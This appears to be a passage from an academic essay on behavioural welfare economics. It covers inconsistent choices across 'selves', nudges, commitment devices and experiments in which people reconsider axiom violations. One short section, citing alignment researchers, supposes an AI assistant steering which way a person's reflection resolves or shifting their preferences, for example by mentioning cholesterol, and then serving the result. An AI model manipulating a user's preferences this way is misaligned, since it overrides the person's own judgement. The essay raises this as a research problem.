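Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping only decisions that a person makes in one go. When someone is dividing a budget over a lifetime, this leads almost exactly to the long-run criterion. After the first day, the person can no longer choose between plans that differ in first-day spending, so no later self can disagree. This is an ingenious defence of the criterion, but the lack of disagreement doesn't show that the first self's judgement is better. The defence doesn't help with the snack, because Ravi made each of his choices in one go, so neither is excluded.

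In his later work, Bernheim separates direct judgements, about what people want for its own sake, from indirect judgements about how to get it. He would overrule only indirect judgements that rest on a misunderstanding. Sunstein (2020) replies in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that direct judgements are rare in practice. Even an apple is usually a means to something else, and a person choosing one has to predict how they will feel. Sunstein would presume that people's choices about their own lives are good for them if the choices are informed and sufficiently free of bias. He would drop the presumption if a choice made someone's life go much worse, for instance by shortening it for little in return. A packet of crisps would hardly make Ravi's life go much worse, so the observer still has to decide whether his lunchtime choice is sufficiently free of bias, which was the original question.

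### Verdicts before and after

Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The standard works well when people would approve both before and after the nudge. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to it. She is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Ted wishes he didn't smoke, and is glad when gruesome pictures on the packet lead him to quit. Sunstein thinks cases like Ted's are common. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, 70% said they did.

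Ravi may be like Ted. If his canteen moved the crisps out of sight, he would approve when he ordered the apple, and perhaps also that evening, but at lunchtime, in between, he would object. So the standard would favour the apple partly because of when the observer asks.

Judging a nudge by what the person later thinks of it is less helpful when the nudge itself shapes that judgment. Suppose Mary would prefer whichever health plan her employer enrolled her in, basic or expensive. The standard excludes any plan she would end up disliking, but it gives no reason to favor either of these two. Sunstein would look directly at her welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. In Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Cheragh has the opposite problem, because she will regret either choice. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and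 she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had written it.

Sometimes a nudge reverses a clear earlier preference. In Sunstein's example, Jonathan liked making calls while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Sunstein leaves open whether the earlier or later preference should count. The later one seems right in Jonathan's case, but mainly because phoning while driving is dangerous.

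In other cases the later verdict seems a poor guide. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. A child she conceives now will have an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at about the age of 40, but a child she conceives in three months will not face that risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for the one she might have had. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a bad reason for her to conceive now.

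### When neither self is impulsive

Derek Parfit described a conflict between two settled sets of values. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks her as someone else. In middle age, he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document.

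The young nobleman and the older one want different things for the land on any date. They don't disagree about how much the future matters, so setting β to 1 doesn't help here. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no ranking, since the nobleman chooses differently at different ages and understands what he is doing each time. Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel bound to the young man, and that the older man might be unable to release her from the promise.

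The older man could reply that the young one was naive and is just as much a stranger to him. Many readers will sympathise with the young man, but that may be because they sympathise with the peasants. If a greedy young man had instead bound his generous older self to keep the land, few people would want the wife to hold him to it. In a more evenly balanced example from Pettigrew, Fernando can commit 10% of his pension payments to effective charities, but he knows that once he retires he will want to give the money to his children. Both wishes are decent, and it is much less clear that he should bind himself.

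It also matters why the preference changed. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, distinguish preferences that change because a person learns something from those that change more fundamentally. If the older nobleman has learned that the gift would ruin the peasants, the young man would presumably want his wife to revoke the document too. If he has simply come to enjoy being rich, the two men will disagree even if they know the same facts.

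In the 1990s, the legal scholars Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about a harder case. Margo was a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches, repeatedly painted much the same picture, and read mysteries without keeping her place. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness once she had dementia. For example, she might now have pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

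Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from their convictions about what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still had pleasant experiences, but he thought she could no longer form such convictions, so her earlier ones should still govern how her life ended. Dresser replied that healthy people often know little about what living with dementia will be like, and that many don't think of their lives as a single story with a fitting end. She also argued that doctors would be treating a woman who was plainly benefiting from being alive, and that if Margo's illness had changed her enough, the directive might even amount to one person deciding that another should die. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later argued that many people with dementia can still value things, even when they need help acting on those values. If so, Dworkin's argument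 applies to fewer patients than he thought.

Bernheim and Rangel would treat the choices of someone with dementia as suspect, and might replace them with those of a similar person whose judgement is sound. But a healthy person with Margo's old convictions might refuse the antibiotics, while one who enjoyed life as much as Margo does now might well accept them. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about which similarity matters. Someone with a recurring mental illness can say between episodes whether they still want to bind their later self, but Margo will not recover to say whether the directive was right.

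### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's answer is to give every self some say. He developed it partly because asking people both before and after a decision can still give the wrong result. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers show how much he values each life:

| When he judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Now, or later if he doesn't adopt | 120 | 128 |
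| Later, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |

A man deciding whether to adopt a child prefers adopting now, and he will still prefer it if he adopts. But adopting would lead to a life he values at 12, while remaining child-free would lead to one he values at 120. Pettigrew thinks he should remain child-free and live with a slight regret.

On Pettigrew's account, the present self decides on behalf of all the others, rather as the head of an organisation decides for its members. For each possible life, it takes a weighted average of how much the selves in that life would value it. If w is the weight on the present self, life as a parent is worth

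128w + 12(1 − w),

and the child-free life is worth 120 whatever the weights, because the man's values don't change if he stays child-free. Pettigrew gives the present self three times the weight of the future one. Life as a parent is then worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, so the man shouldn't adopt. If the present self has 19 times the weight, life as a parent is worth 0.95 × 128 + 0.05 × 12 = 122.2, and he should. The answer changes when w is about 0.93.

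In Pettigrew's view, people should give every self some weight, unless they find its values morally abhorrent. They may owe more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision will affect most. They are otherwise free to favour the selves most like them. Two people with the same present and future values could therefore choose differently without either being irrational. The exception for abhorrent values is little help to the nobleman, since the young socialist and the older landowner might each use it to exclude the other.

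Intense feelings can also dominate the average. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but will value being a parent at 128 if he becomes one. If his present self gets three times the weight of his future self, life as a parent averages 38, well above 12. Adopting would still win if the future self had only slightly more than a thirtieth of the total weight. By Pettigrew's test, a government could then legitimately nudge the man into adopting, although Pettigrew had first presented such a nudge as plainly wrong.

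Another problem is putting different selves on the same scale. If last week's Ravi and today's Ravi have equal weight, the apple averages (4 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4.5 and the crisps average (3 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4.5, a tie. Doubling last week's numbers to 8 and 6 doesn't change what he preferred or would have ordered then, but the apple now wins by 6.5 to 6. To use these averages, an observer must know how strongly one self feels compared with the other, and can't tell that from Ravi's choices.

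### Letting the selves vote

Voting avoids this problem because it needs only rankings. Suppose that Ana has a free Saturday and could go for a long run, see friends or catch up on work. Three parts of her rank the options differently:

| Part of Ana | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about health | Run | Friends | Work |
| Cares most about company | Friends | Work | Run |
| Cares most about her career | Work | Run | Friends |

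Suppose three parts of a person vote on whether to run, see friends or work. Running beats seeing friends by two votes to one, because the parts that care about health and career both prefer it. Seeing friends beats working by two to one, and working beats running by two to one. Each part has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for ordinary elections in the 18th century.

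Holding the votes in stages produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order. If Ana first compares running with friends, running wins and then loses to work. If she first compares friends with work, friends win and then lose to running. So an observer who sets the order can choose the winner. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of conditions that seem fair. Pettigrew notes that the theorem doesn't apply to his weighted averages, because they use how strongly each self prefers the options as well as how it ranks them. But the observer again has to compare strength of feeling between selves.

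### The parts and their compromise

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Mindermann on the proof that any goals are compatible with any behaviour, imagines a person with two parts. The long-term part doesn't want the person to live beyond 100, while the short-term part always wants to survive the coming year. Both preferences can be satisfied for decades, but eventually only one can be. If nobody intervenes, the person will keep believing that they shouldn't live past 100 but will never want to die this year. Like the self-torturer, they could make a series of choices they welcome and reach an outcome they had wanted to avoid.

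The person also wants the two parts to agree eventually, which seems to be a reason to help them reflect, but this wish doesn't determine which preference an AI should keep. Armstrong supposes that the AI could prompt reflection in two ways. One would lead the person to give up the wish to die by 100, and the other would lead them to give up the resistance to dying when the time came. Both would make the person consistent, and they might well endorse either result afterwards. Philosophers already worried that reflection could lead to different conclusions, and in Armstrong's example the AI can choose which one the person reaches.

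Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, calls the general difficulty self-unalignment. A person's parts want different things, so an AI could try to serve either the parts or the compromise they have currently reached. Kulveit argues that these are different aims.

Bernheim notes that β can also represent how much bargaining power a far-sighted planner has against a doer who cares only about the moment. Ravi's planner values the apple at 8 and the crisps at 6, while his doer values them at 2 and 6. If they have equal power, the apple is worth 5 to the pair and the crisps are worth 6, so Ravi takes the crisps. If a good night's sleep raises the planner's share to 0.7, the apple is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, and he takes the apple, even though the planner and the doer each value the snacks as they did the day before.

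An assistant that served the compromise would bring Ravi crisps when he was tired and an apple when he was rested. It could also shift the compromise, for instance by mentioning his cholesterol just before lunch, and then serve the new one. An assistant that served the parts, the planner and the doer, would work with the same two sets of preferences every day. It might look for something both would like better, such as salted nuts with 7 units of pleasure and 3 of health, which the planner would value at 10 and the doer at 7. If it found nothing like that, it would have to decide how much each part should count, and the influence each happened to have over Ravi that day would be only one possible answer.

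## Laboratory experiments in which people reconsider inconsistent choices

If an assistant can't tell whether to side with Ravi's planner or his doer, it could show Ravi both choices and ask which he would change. Experimenters have been doing something similar since the 1960s, mostly with gambles. If people withdraw a choice, an economist has a reason to exclude it from the welfare-relevant choices.

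Savage had tried this on himself after choosing between Allais's gambles at a symposium in Paris in May 1952. The lottery tickets that led him to switch from gamble 4 to gamble 3 look like this in a table:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
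| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

With the last column covered, the two choice problems are identical. Under the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms, people should ignore outcomes that are the same whichever gamble they choose. His original choices, gambles 1 and 4, violated that principle and therefore his own theory, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) note in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

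The table doesn't prove that those choices were a mistake. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais meant the gambles as an argument about what a rational person would choose. Someone on Allais's side could point out that whoever draws ticket 1 under gamble 2 has turned down a certain $500,000 and gets nothing. Under gamble 4 they also get nothing, but 89 other tickets also pay nothing, so they may find it easier to forgive themselves. A person who cares about that difference could study the tickets at length and still keep both choices, which would make the violation intentional.

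### Early experiments with arguments on both sides

Savage was reviewing a theory he had developed himself, so his change of mind isn't much evidence about anyone else. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon published a study of business executives. They made choices, read arguments for and against five axioms, and discussed the axioms with him for about half an hour before he let them revise their choices. According to *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), most of the choices agreed with the axioms either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have steered the executives unintentionally. In 1969 Amos Tversky found that undergraduates often chose in cycles but endorsed transitivity when he pointed the cycle out.

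In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Tversky replaced the conversation with written arguments. In one experiment, people read the arguments after choosing, and few changed their answers. In another, people read the arguments first. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet most of them chose as the axiom requires in Allais's problem. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found the same kind of mismatch between ratings and choices in 1979, when they asked people to rate 20 rules. An observer who wanted to know these people's considered view would have to decide whether to rely on their ratings or their choices.

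### Showing people their own conflicts

Benjamin and colleagues wanted people to notice a conflict without hearing any arguments about it. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, with each amount being what they would have to live on every year from the age of 65. In one version, a safe plan chosen at 35 paid $100,000 a year for certain. A risky plan led, with equal chances, to one of two further choices at 50:

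- $150,000 for certain, or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000
- $72,000 for certain, or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000

In the first stage, each student made 37 choices based on these plans, which the computer displayed in seven different ways. For example, a student might plan to take the certain $150,000 if that choice came up and to gamble if the other one did. The computer showed this plan once as a two-step gamble and once as a single gamble with a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. Both versions give the student the same chances of having the same amounts to live on. But in one comparison of this kind, 25% of students chose a plan when they saw it in steps and 43% chose it when they saw it as a single gamble.

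In the second stage, the computer showed students pairs of their own choices that conflicted. Students had to say whether the situations were different enough that it made sense to choose differently, or whether the choices should be the same. They could change one choice, change both or leave them alone. If their choices formed a cycle, they could rank the options or tick a box to decline. The computer also showed them a random quarter of the pairs that already agreed, so that being asked about a pair didn't always mean there was a conflict. Students went through the whole procedure twice in each session, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later to do it again.

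Those 237 students revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs to make them agree, but only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. They started with 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies. That share fell to 11.0% by the end of the first session, rose to 15.1% at the start of the second, and ended at 8.4%. Cycles fell from 38.1% of the possible number to 5.3%.

When students revised a pair, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for the axiom. But a student whose wants changed during the experiment may have been forming a preference, which would make the revised choice poor evidence of what the student wanted beforehand.

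If the students were discovering preferences they already had, they should have made the same final choices in both sessions. Among those who saw the same amounts of money each time, the initial answers matched 72.5% of the time and the revised answers 77.7%. Random choices would have matched about half the time. Reconsidering therefore removed only about a fifth of the disagreement between sessions, compared with about half of the inconsistencies within each session.

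Students broke one axiom about as often at the end of the experiment (14.2% of the time) as at the start (13.9%). Under this axiom, a choice at age 50 shouldn't depend on whether the person turned down the safe plan at 35. Perhaps someone who has given up a certain $100,000 feels differently about the risk of ending up with $52,000 than someone who never had the offer. Benjamin and colleagues modeled this idea, and their model predicts that people will take more risks after turning down the safe plan. But students moved towards more risk about as often as towards less. Some of them may well have broken the axiom intentionally, though the experiment doesn't show their reasons.

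### Choosing the rules first

Benjamin and colleagues never told students which axioms they had broken. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), by contrast, began by asking people about the axioms in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, each saw pictures of six axioms, in which coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each axiom, participants could let the rule choose for them or make the choice themselves, and their answers could affect how much they earned.

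Some people might accept any rule a researcher showed them. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added control axioms, which are the opposites of the real ones. Under the control for transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should take C over A. On average, people accepted about 85% of the real axioms and 10% of the controls.

People who had accepted an axiom were no better at following it than people who hadn't. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The computer then showed people each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and the gambles they had chosen. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these conflicts, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. With the control axioms, they dropped the axiom more often (35%) than they changed their choices (20%).

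The results varied a great deal between axioms. The last two columns show how often people resolved a conflict by changing their gambles:

| Axiom | What it requires | To fit the axiom | To fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 78% | 14% |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 66% | 0% |
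| Consistency | Choose the same way whenever you face the same pair | 79% | 43% |
| Branch independence | If two gambles share a part, replacing it in both shouldn't change your choice | 55% | 25% |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which you prefer | 34% | 24% |
| Dominance | If one gamble gives a better chance of beating any given amount, take it | 29% | 44% |

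Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data. The original analysis had counted every conflict separately, which gave extra weight to people who broke many rules and to axioms with more test questions. Bayle and colleagues calculated one revision rate per person for each axiom. Overall, people still revised more for the axioms than for their opposites, but the difference was clear for only two of the six axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

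For consistency and branch independence, the problem may just be too little data, since their opposites produced only seven and eight conflicts, respectively. The result is more worrying for independence, which is closely related to the principle behind Savage's revision. Nielsen and Rehbeck had already tested independence separately with 500 people online, who changed their gambles in 31% of conflicts with the axiom and 31% of conflicts with its opposite.

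Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite. Before that, 78% of them had accepted the axiom and 51% had accepted the opposite, so at least 29% had accepted both, probably without all of them having thought about what the rules meant.

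Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who keep violating independence are rejecting the axiom, but also that people may not recognise their violations because they find rules about mixed gambles hard to follow. The difference matters to an observer because someone who never noticed the conflict might withdraw the choice if they did, whereas someone who understands the axiom and still breaks it is doing so intentionally. How often people revise their choices doesn't show which explanation is right.

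### People who keep the violation

Slovic and Tversky's result has held up in a larger experiment. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the original experiment had only 29 subjects, who chose between imaginary gambles. In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, Humphrey and Kruse (2024) had 147 people choose between gambles like Allais's for real money. Reading arguments for the sure-thing principle didn't make people more likely to follow it overall. Those who broke it after reading the arguments mostly did so in the way Allais would have expected, a pattern absent from their earlier choices. Thinking about the principle seems to have helped some people see why they wanted to break it.

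Herweg and colleagues kept the three steps of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment but changed many of the details. They tested four of the axioms on 237 people in Bonn, left out the control axioms, and called the real ones "choice assistants". They also chose gambles that people might have a reason to choose between in a way that breaks an axiom, such as these:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
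|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Gambles A and B both give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so choosing B violates the dominance axiom. But there is a 20% chance that A will pay nothing and B will pay €30. A person might choose B to avoid regretting A in that case.

At the end, each person reviewed all their choices about an axiom together. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the axiom, and intentional if they ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. Of the 948 cases, one for each pairing of a person with an axiom, 59% had no violation, 25% had a clear violation and 16% were hard to classify. About 70% of the clear violations were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and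 91% for branch independence.

Just under half of the participants fell into a clear category. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke at least one by mistake, and 52% broke at least one intentionally.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted revisions only by people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it, whereas Herweg and colleagues counted everyone's. When Herweg and colleagues left out people who hadn't accepted the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

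Both ways of counting can mislead. Leaving out people who reject an axiom removes those most likely to break it on purpose. But including them treats refusing a choice assistant as rejecting the axiom, even though some people may refuse because they like to choose for themselves or expect to follow the axiom anyway.

Fatigue may also have affected the results. In Bonn, a violation counted as a mistake only if the person changed at least one gamble. Someone who had rejected the axiom and broken it could change nothing, and the violation would count as intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs of fatigue in a version of their experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves. Participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

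Herweg and colleagues considered this possibility and found that people changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the cases classified as intentional, compared with 3% of those classified as mistakes. So at least some of the people who violated the axiom intentionally had reconsidered it. In the other 71% of the intentional cases, though, people had rejected the axiom from the beginning, and it is harder to tell whether they reconsidered it.

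The experiments also differed in how easily people could see a reason to break an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck drew their rules with coloured circles. Benjamin and colleagues raised the concern that this makes a rule look simple and sensible, while nothing on the screen suggests why anyone would object to it. The real axioms may also have looked better next to absurd rules. In Bonn, where people saw no absurd rules, they accepted the axioms 61% of the time on average, and branch independence only 40% of the time.

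To find out how much the layout of the gambles mattered, Herweg and colleagues showed 112 other people plain lists of prizes and their chances, like the ones Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. For transitivity, consistency and branch independence, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were still intentional, but nobody broke the dominance axiom. A list makes it easy to see that gamble A has the better odds, but it doesn't show that B would sometimes have paid €30 when A paid nothing. So people who chose B in the other layouts may have misread the odds or wanted to avoid regret.

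Another possible cause is pressure to please the experimenter, since pointing out a conflict can suggest that the person ought to fix it. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have done this. The screen told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different option in another, and the researchers later recommended replacing "but" with "and". They had also given matching options the same letters, which may have hinted at the expected answer.

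The students left nearly all their consistent pairs alone, which shows they didn't change answers just because someone asked about them, but not how much pressure they felt when the computer told them two of their answers conflicted. Students rarely said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, and they said it less often after revising a conflict than after keeping one. That is somewhat reassuring, though people may not notice such pressure or want to admit it.

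Control axioms are a partial safeguard. They can identify people who agree with everything, but not people who accept a sensible-looking rule because they think it is the right answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that their method also reduces embarrassment, because people compare their choices with a rule they accepted themselves. They add that Slovic and Tversky's subjects made few revisions even after reading an explanation of their violations, so the pressure to revise can't always be very strong.

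Slovic and Tversky recognised that the more an experimenter does to make sure people understand an axiom, the more pressure those people may feel to follow it. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman avoided this problem by not mentioning any axioms. They gave people 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of their answers. Benjamin and colleagues report that the average score for consistency with expected utility theory rose from 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 is the maximum. So people corrected some of their choices without having the axioms explained, but many inconsistencies remained.

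Some of the conflicting results may also be compatible. Benjamin and colleagues had divided the independence axiom into six simpler ones. Students corrected most of their violations of the axiom about multiplying out chances, and the violation rate fell from 26.1% to 8.9%. They kept violating the axiom about a guaranteed income they had turned down. Someone on Allais's side might cite something similar as a reason for choosing gambles 1 and 4. People who break the independence axiom may therefore be making a mistake about the odds, expressing a view about what they gave up, or both.

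### Three other signs of a bad choice

An observer who didn't trust people's revisions could look for other signs that a choice should not count. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three such signs in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, who knew the person's aims and could work out the best way to achieve them, would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake, because someone who takes a shortcut to save effort may be acting sensibly even though a person with more time could do better.

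Researchers have looked at two common patterns. Some people turn down favourable bets even when very little money is at stake. People may also change their preference when the chances of winning shrink by the same factor, which economists call the common ratio effect. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30, even though the second choice only divides both chances by four.

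The three tests gave different results:

| Test | Sign that a choice is improvable | What it implies about the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person has misunderstood something important about the options | It gives no reason to think they are improvable |
| Confidence | The person doubts that they chose well | People who don't show them are making the improvable choices |
| Comparison | The person does the same in a similar task without risk, where there is a right answer | They are improvable |

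Economists using different tests could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same gambles. Bernheim and colleagues found problems with all three tests. In the risk-free tasks, where they could check the answers, the test of understanding missed a substantial share of the wrong choices. It may therefore also have missed many choices between gambles that could have been improved.

Low confidence often had little to do with whether people thought they could have chosen better. Some worried that a gamble would turn out badly, and others found the options about equally good. The comparison test had a different problem, because some people mistook the risk-free tasks for gambles and treated them the same way. When people understood that there was no risk, both patterns became much weaker in those tasks but remained strong in the gambles.

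People couldn't reconsider their choices in any of the three tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether letting them do so would work better. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that economists need new or improved methods.

### From gambles to procrastination

Nearly all of these experiments are about risk. In one exception, which Benjamin and colleagues describe, Shane Frederick and Daniel Read studied how people discount delayed payments. People usually discount $10 more steeply than $1,000, though many economists think the size of the payment shouldn't matter. When Frederick and Read asked people about both amounts together, the difference didn't shrink. Either people rejected the principle or they didn't see that it applied. The experiment didn't test whether people would defend a plan they had abandoned when the time came to carry it out.

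Other researchers have cited low confidence as part of the evidence that hyperbolic discounting of money is a mistake. The findings of Bernheim and colleagues weaken that evidence, because their subjects often reported low confidence without thinking they had chosen badly. But they tested this with gambles and found that the meaning of low confidence varied between kinds of task, so it would have to be checked separately for choices between payments on different dates.

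Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to test axioms about time. Under one such axiom, a preference between two dated rewards shouldn't change if both dates move by the same number of days. Ana might accept that rule, see that her plan and her delay conflict with it, and decide that the delay was the mistake. But she would be reviewing both choices at a time when she didn't have to start writing. People in the gambling experiments also reviewed both choices at the same moment, and neither choice required immediate effort.

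To find out whether Ana's delay was a mistake, an experimenter would have to ask her on Sunday, the day before she was supposed to start work, and again on Monday. If she withdrew the delay both times, that would be good evidence that it was a mistake. If she withdrew the delay on Sunday and the plan on Monday, reconsidering would only have reproduced the conflict. Of these experiments, Benjamin and colleagues' comparison between sessions comes closest to this design. It used hypothetical money that would not arrive for decades, yet more than a fifth of the revised answers differed between sessions.

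## Experiments on procrastination and self-imposed commitments

An experimenter could offer Ana a way to bind herself, instead of asking her on Sunday and again on Monday which choice she would withdraw. Suppose that on Sunday she can hand a friend $50, which she loses if the report isn't written by Monday night. If she expects to want the same thing on Monday as she does on Sunday, the deal can only hurt her. She will either write the report anyway or lose $50 because something more important came up. A person with consistent preferences has no reason to pay to remove an option or to attach a penalty to one. So if Ana accepts, she probably expects her preference to change by Monday and wants to make sure she still acts on the one she has on Sunday.

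Economists often interpret demand for commitment in this way. The interpretation appeals to an observer because Ana takes a side without being asked to theorise about her selves. But only Sunday's Ana has taken that side, and an observer learns much less if she refuses to commit. She may naively expect not to delay, or she may foresee the delay and think it will be reasonable.

### Do the people who change their minds ask for commitment?

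If the inference is right, and people partly understand their own tendencies, those who abandon their plans should want commitment more than those who keep them. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, tested this with tedious work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week study and paid $100 at the end to those who completed it. Participants copied rows of blurred Greek letters and cleared rows in the video game Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute.

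In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second week and the third. In the second week, with some of the work due that day, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. On average, the 80 people in the main analysis assigned 26.59 tasks to the second week when they planned ahead and 24.12 in the second week itself, about 9% fewer.

That result may understate present bias, because the researchers chose one of each person's 20 answers at random to count, and any particular answer given on the day had only a 9% chance of being chosen. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain.

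In the fourth week, Augenblick and colleagues' participants planned another round of work that they could later revise. This time they also chose whether the plan or the revision would have a 90% chance of counting. When neither option cost money, 59% chose to give the plan the 90% chance. The people who chose this commitment had tended to cut back their plans more in the first round, dropping an average of 3.58 tasks when the day came, compared with 0.89 for the others.

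But hardly anyone would pay for it. When favouring the plan cost 25 cents, 91% favoured the revision, and when favouring the revision cost 25 cents, 90% favoured the plan. The argument about Ana's $50 depends on the commitment costing something, because someone who doesn't care either way may well accept a free one.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered a commitment with more serious consequences. Working with a rural bank in the Philippines, they designed a savings account that clients could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, except in emergencies such as a hospital bill. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the main difference was the lock. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 opened one.

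The researchers had already asked these clients to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and between similar payments in six and seven months. More than a quarter were impatient about the first choice and more patient about the second, as present bias predicts. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the locked account. For men the difference was 4.6 points, which could be due to chance. About a fifth of clients showed the opposite pattern, and they were no more likely than others to open it.

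A client might also lock up her money to keep it from her relatives. Ashraf and colleagues doubted that wives were hiding savings from their husbands, because married women weren't more likely than single women to open an account, and wives in that region usually manage the household's money. But many single women there live with their extended families, and some may have wanted to protect their savings from those relatives. An account opened for that reason wouldn't be evidence that the client was in conflict with herself.

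Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, found the opposite relationship between changing one's mind and wanting commitment. Their 389 subjects were customers of two grocery stores in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Each week they used a fixed budget to order from a list of 20 foods for delivery a week later. With the first delivery, the driver surprised them by offering to exchange up to four items. Everything on offer had been available when they ordered, yet 46% made at least one exchange. The new baskets contained fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mainly from fat.

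Before a later delivery, the customers could give up the chance to make exchanges, and 53% did. The share was 44% among those who had made exchanges the first time and 60% among those who had kept their original order. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. They also note that in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, inconsistency explained only about 5% of the variation in who wanted commitment.

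Something other than naivety could explain the grocery result. A customer who swapped her spinach for crisps and enjoyed them may have expected to do it again and seen no reason to prevent it. Her refusal to commit would then mean that, on reflection, she endorsed the choice she makes at the door. The customers who had made no exchanges gave up very little by committing, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they foresaw a conflict.

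### Accepting two opposite commitments

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested the inference more directly. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option was chosen by 49%, which meant risking $80 to put pressure on themselves. The researchers then offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if members visited 11 times or fewer. They repeated both offers with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

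Between 27% and 34% of members accepted a contract to go less. Some might have had a reason, such as a student who exercises to avoid revising for exams. But nearly half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted the contract to go less at the same threshold. Nobody can want to push herself both to 12 visits and below 12, so an observer who took each acceptance as support for one side of an inner conflict would find these members supporting both sides.

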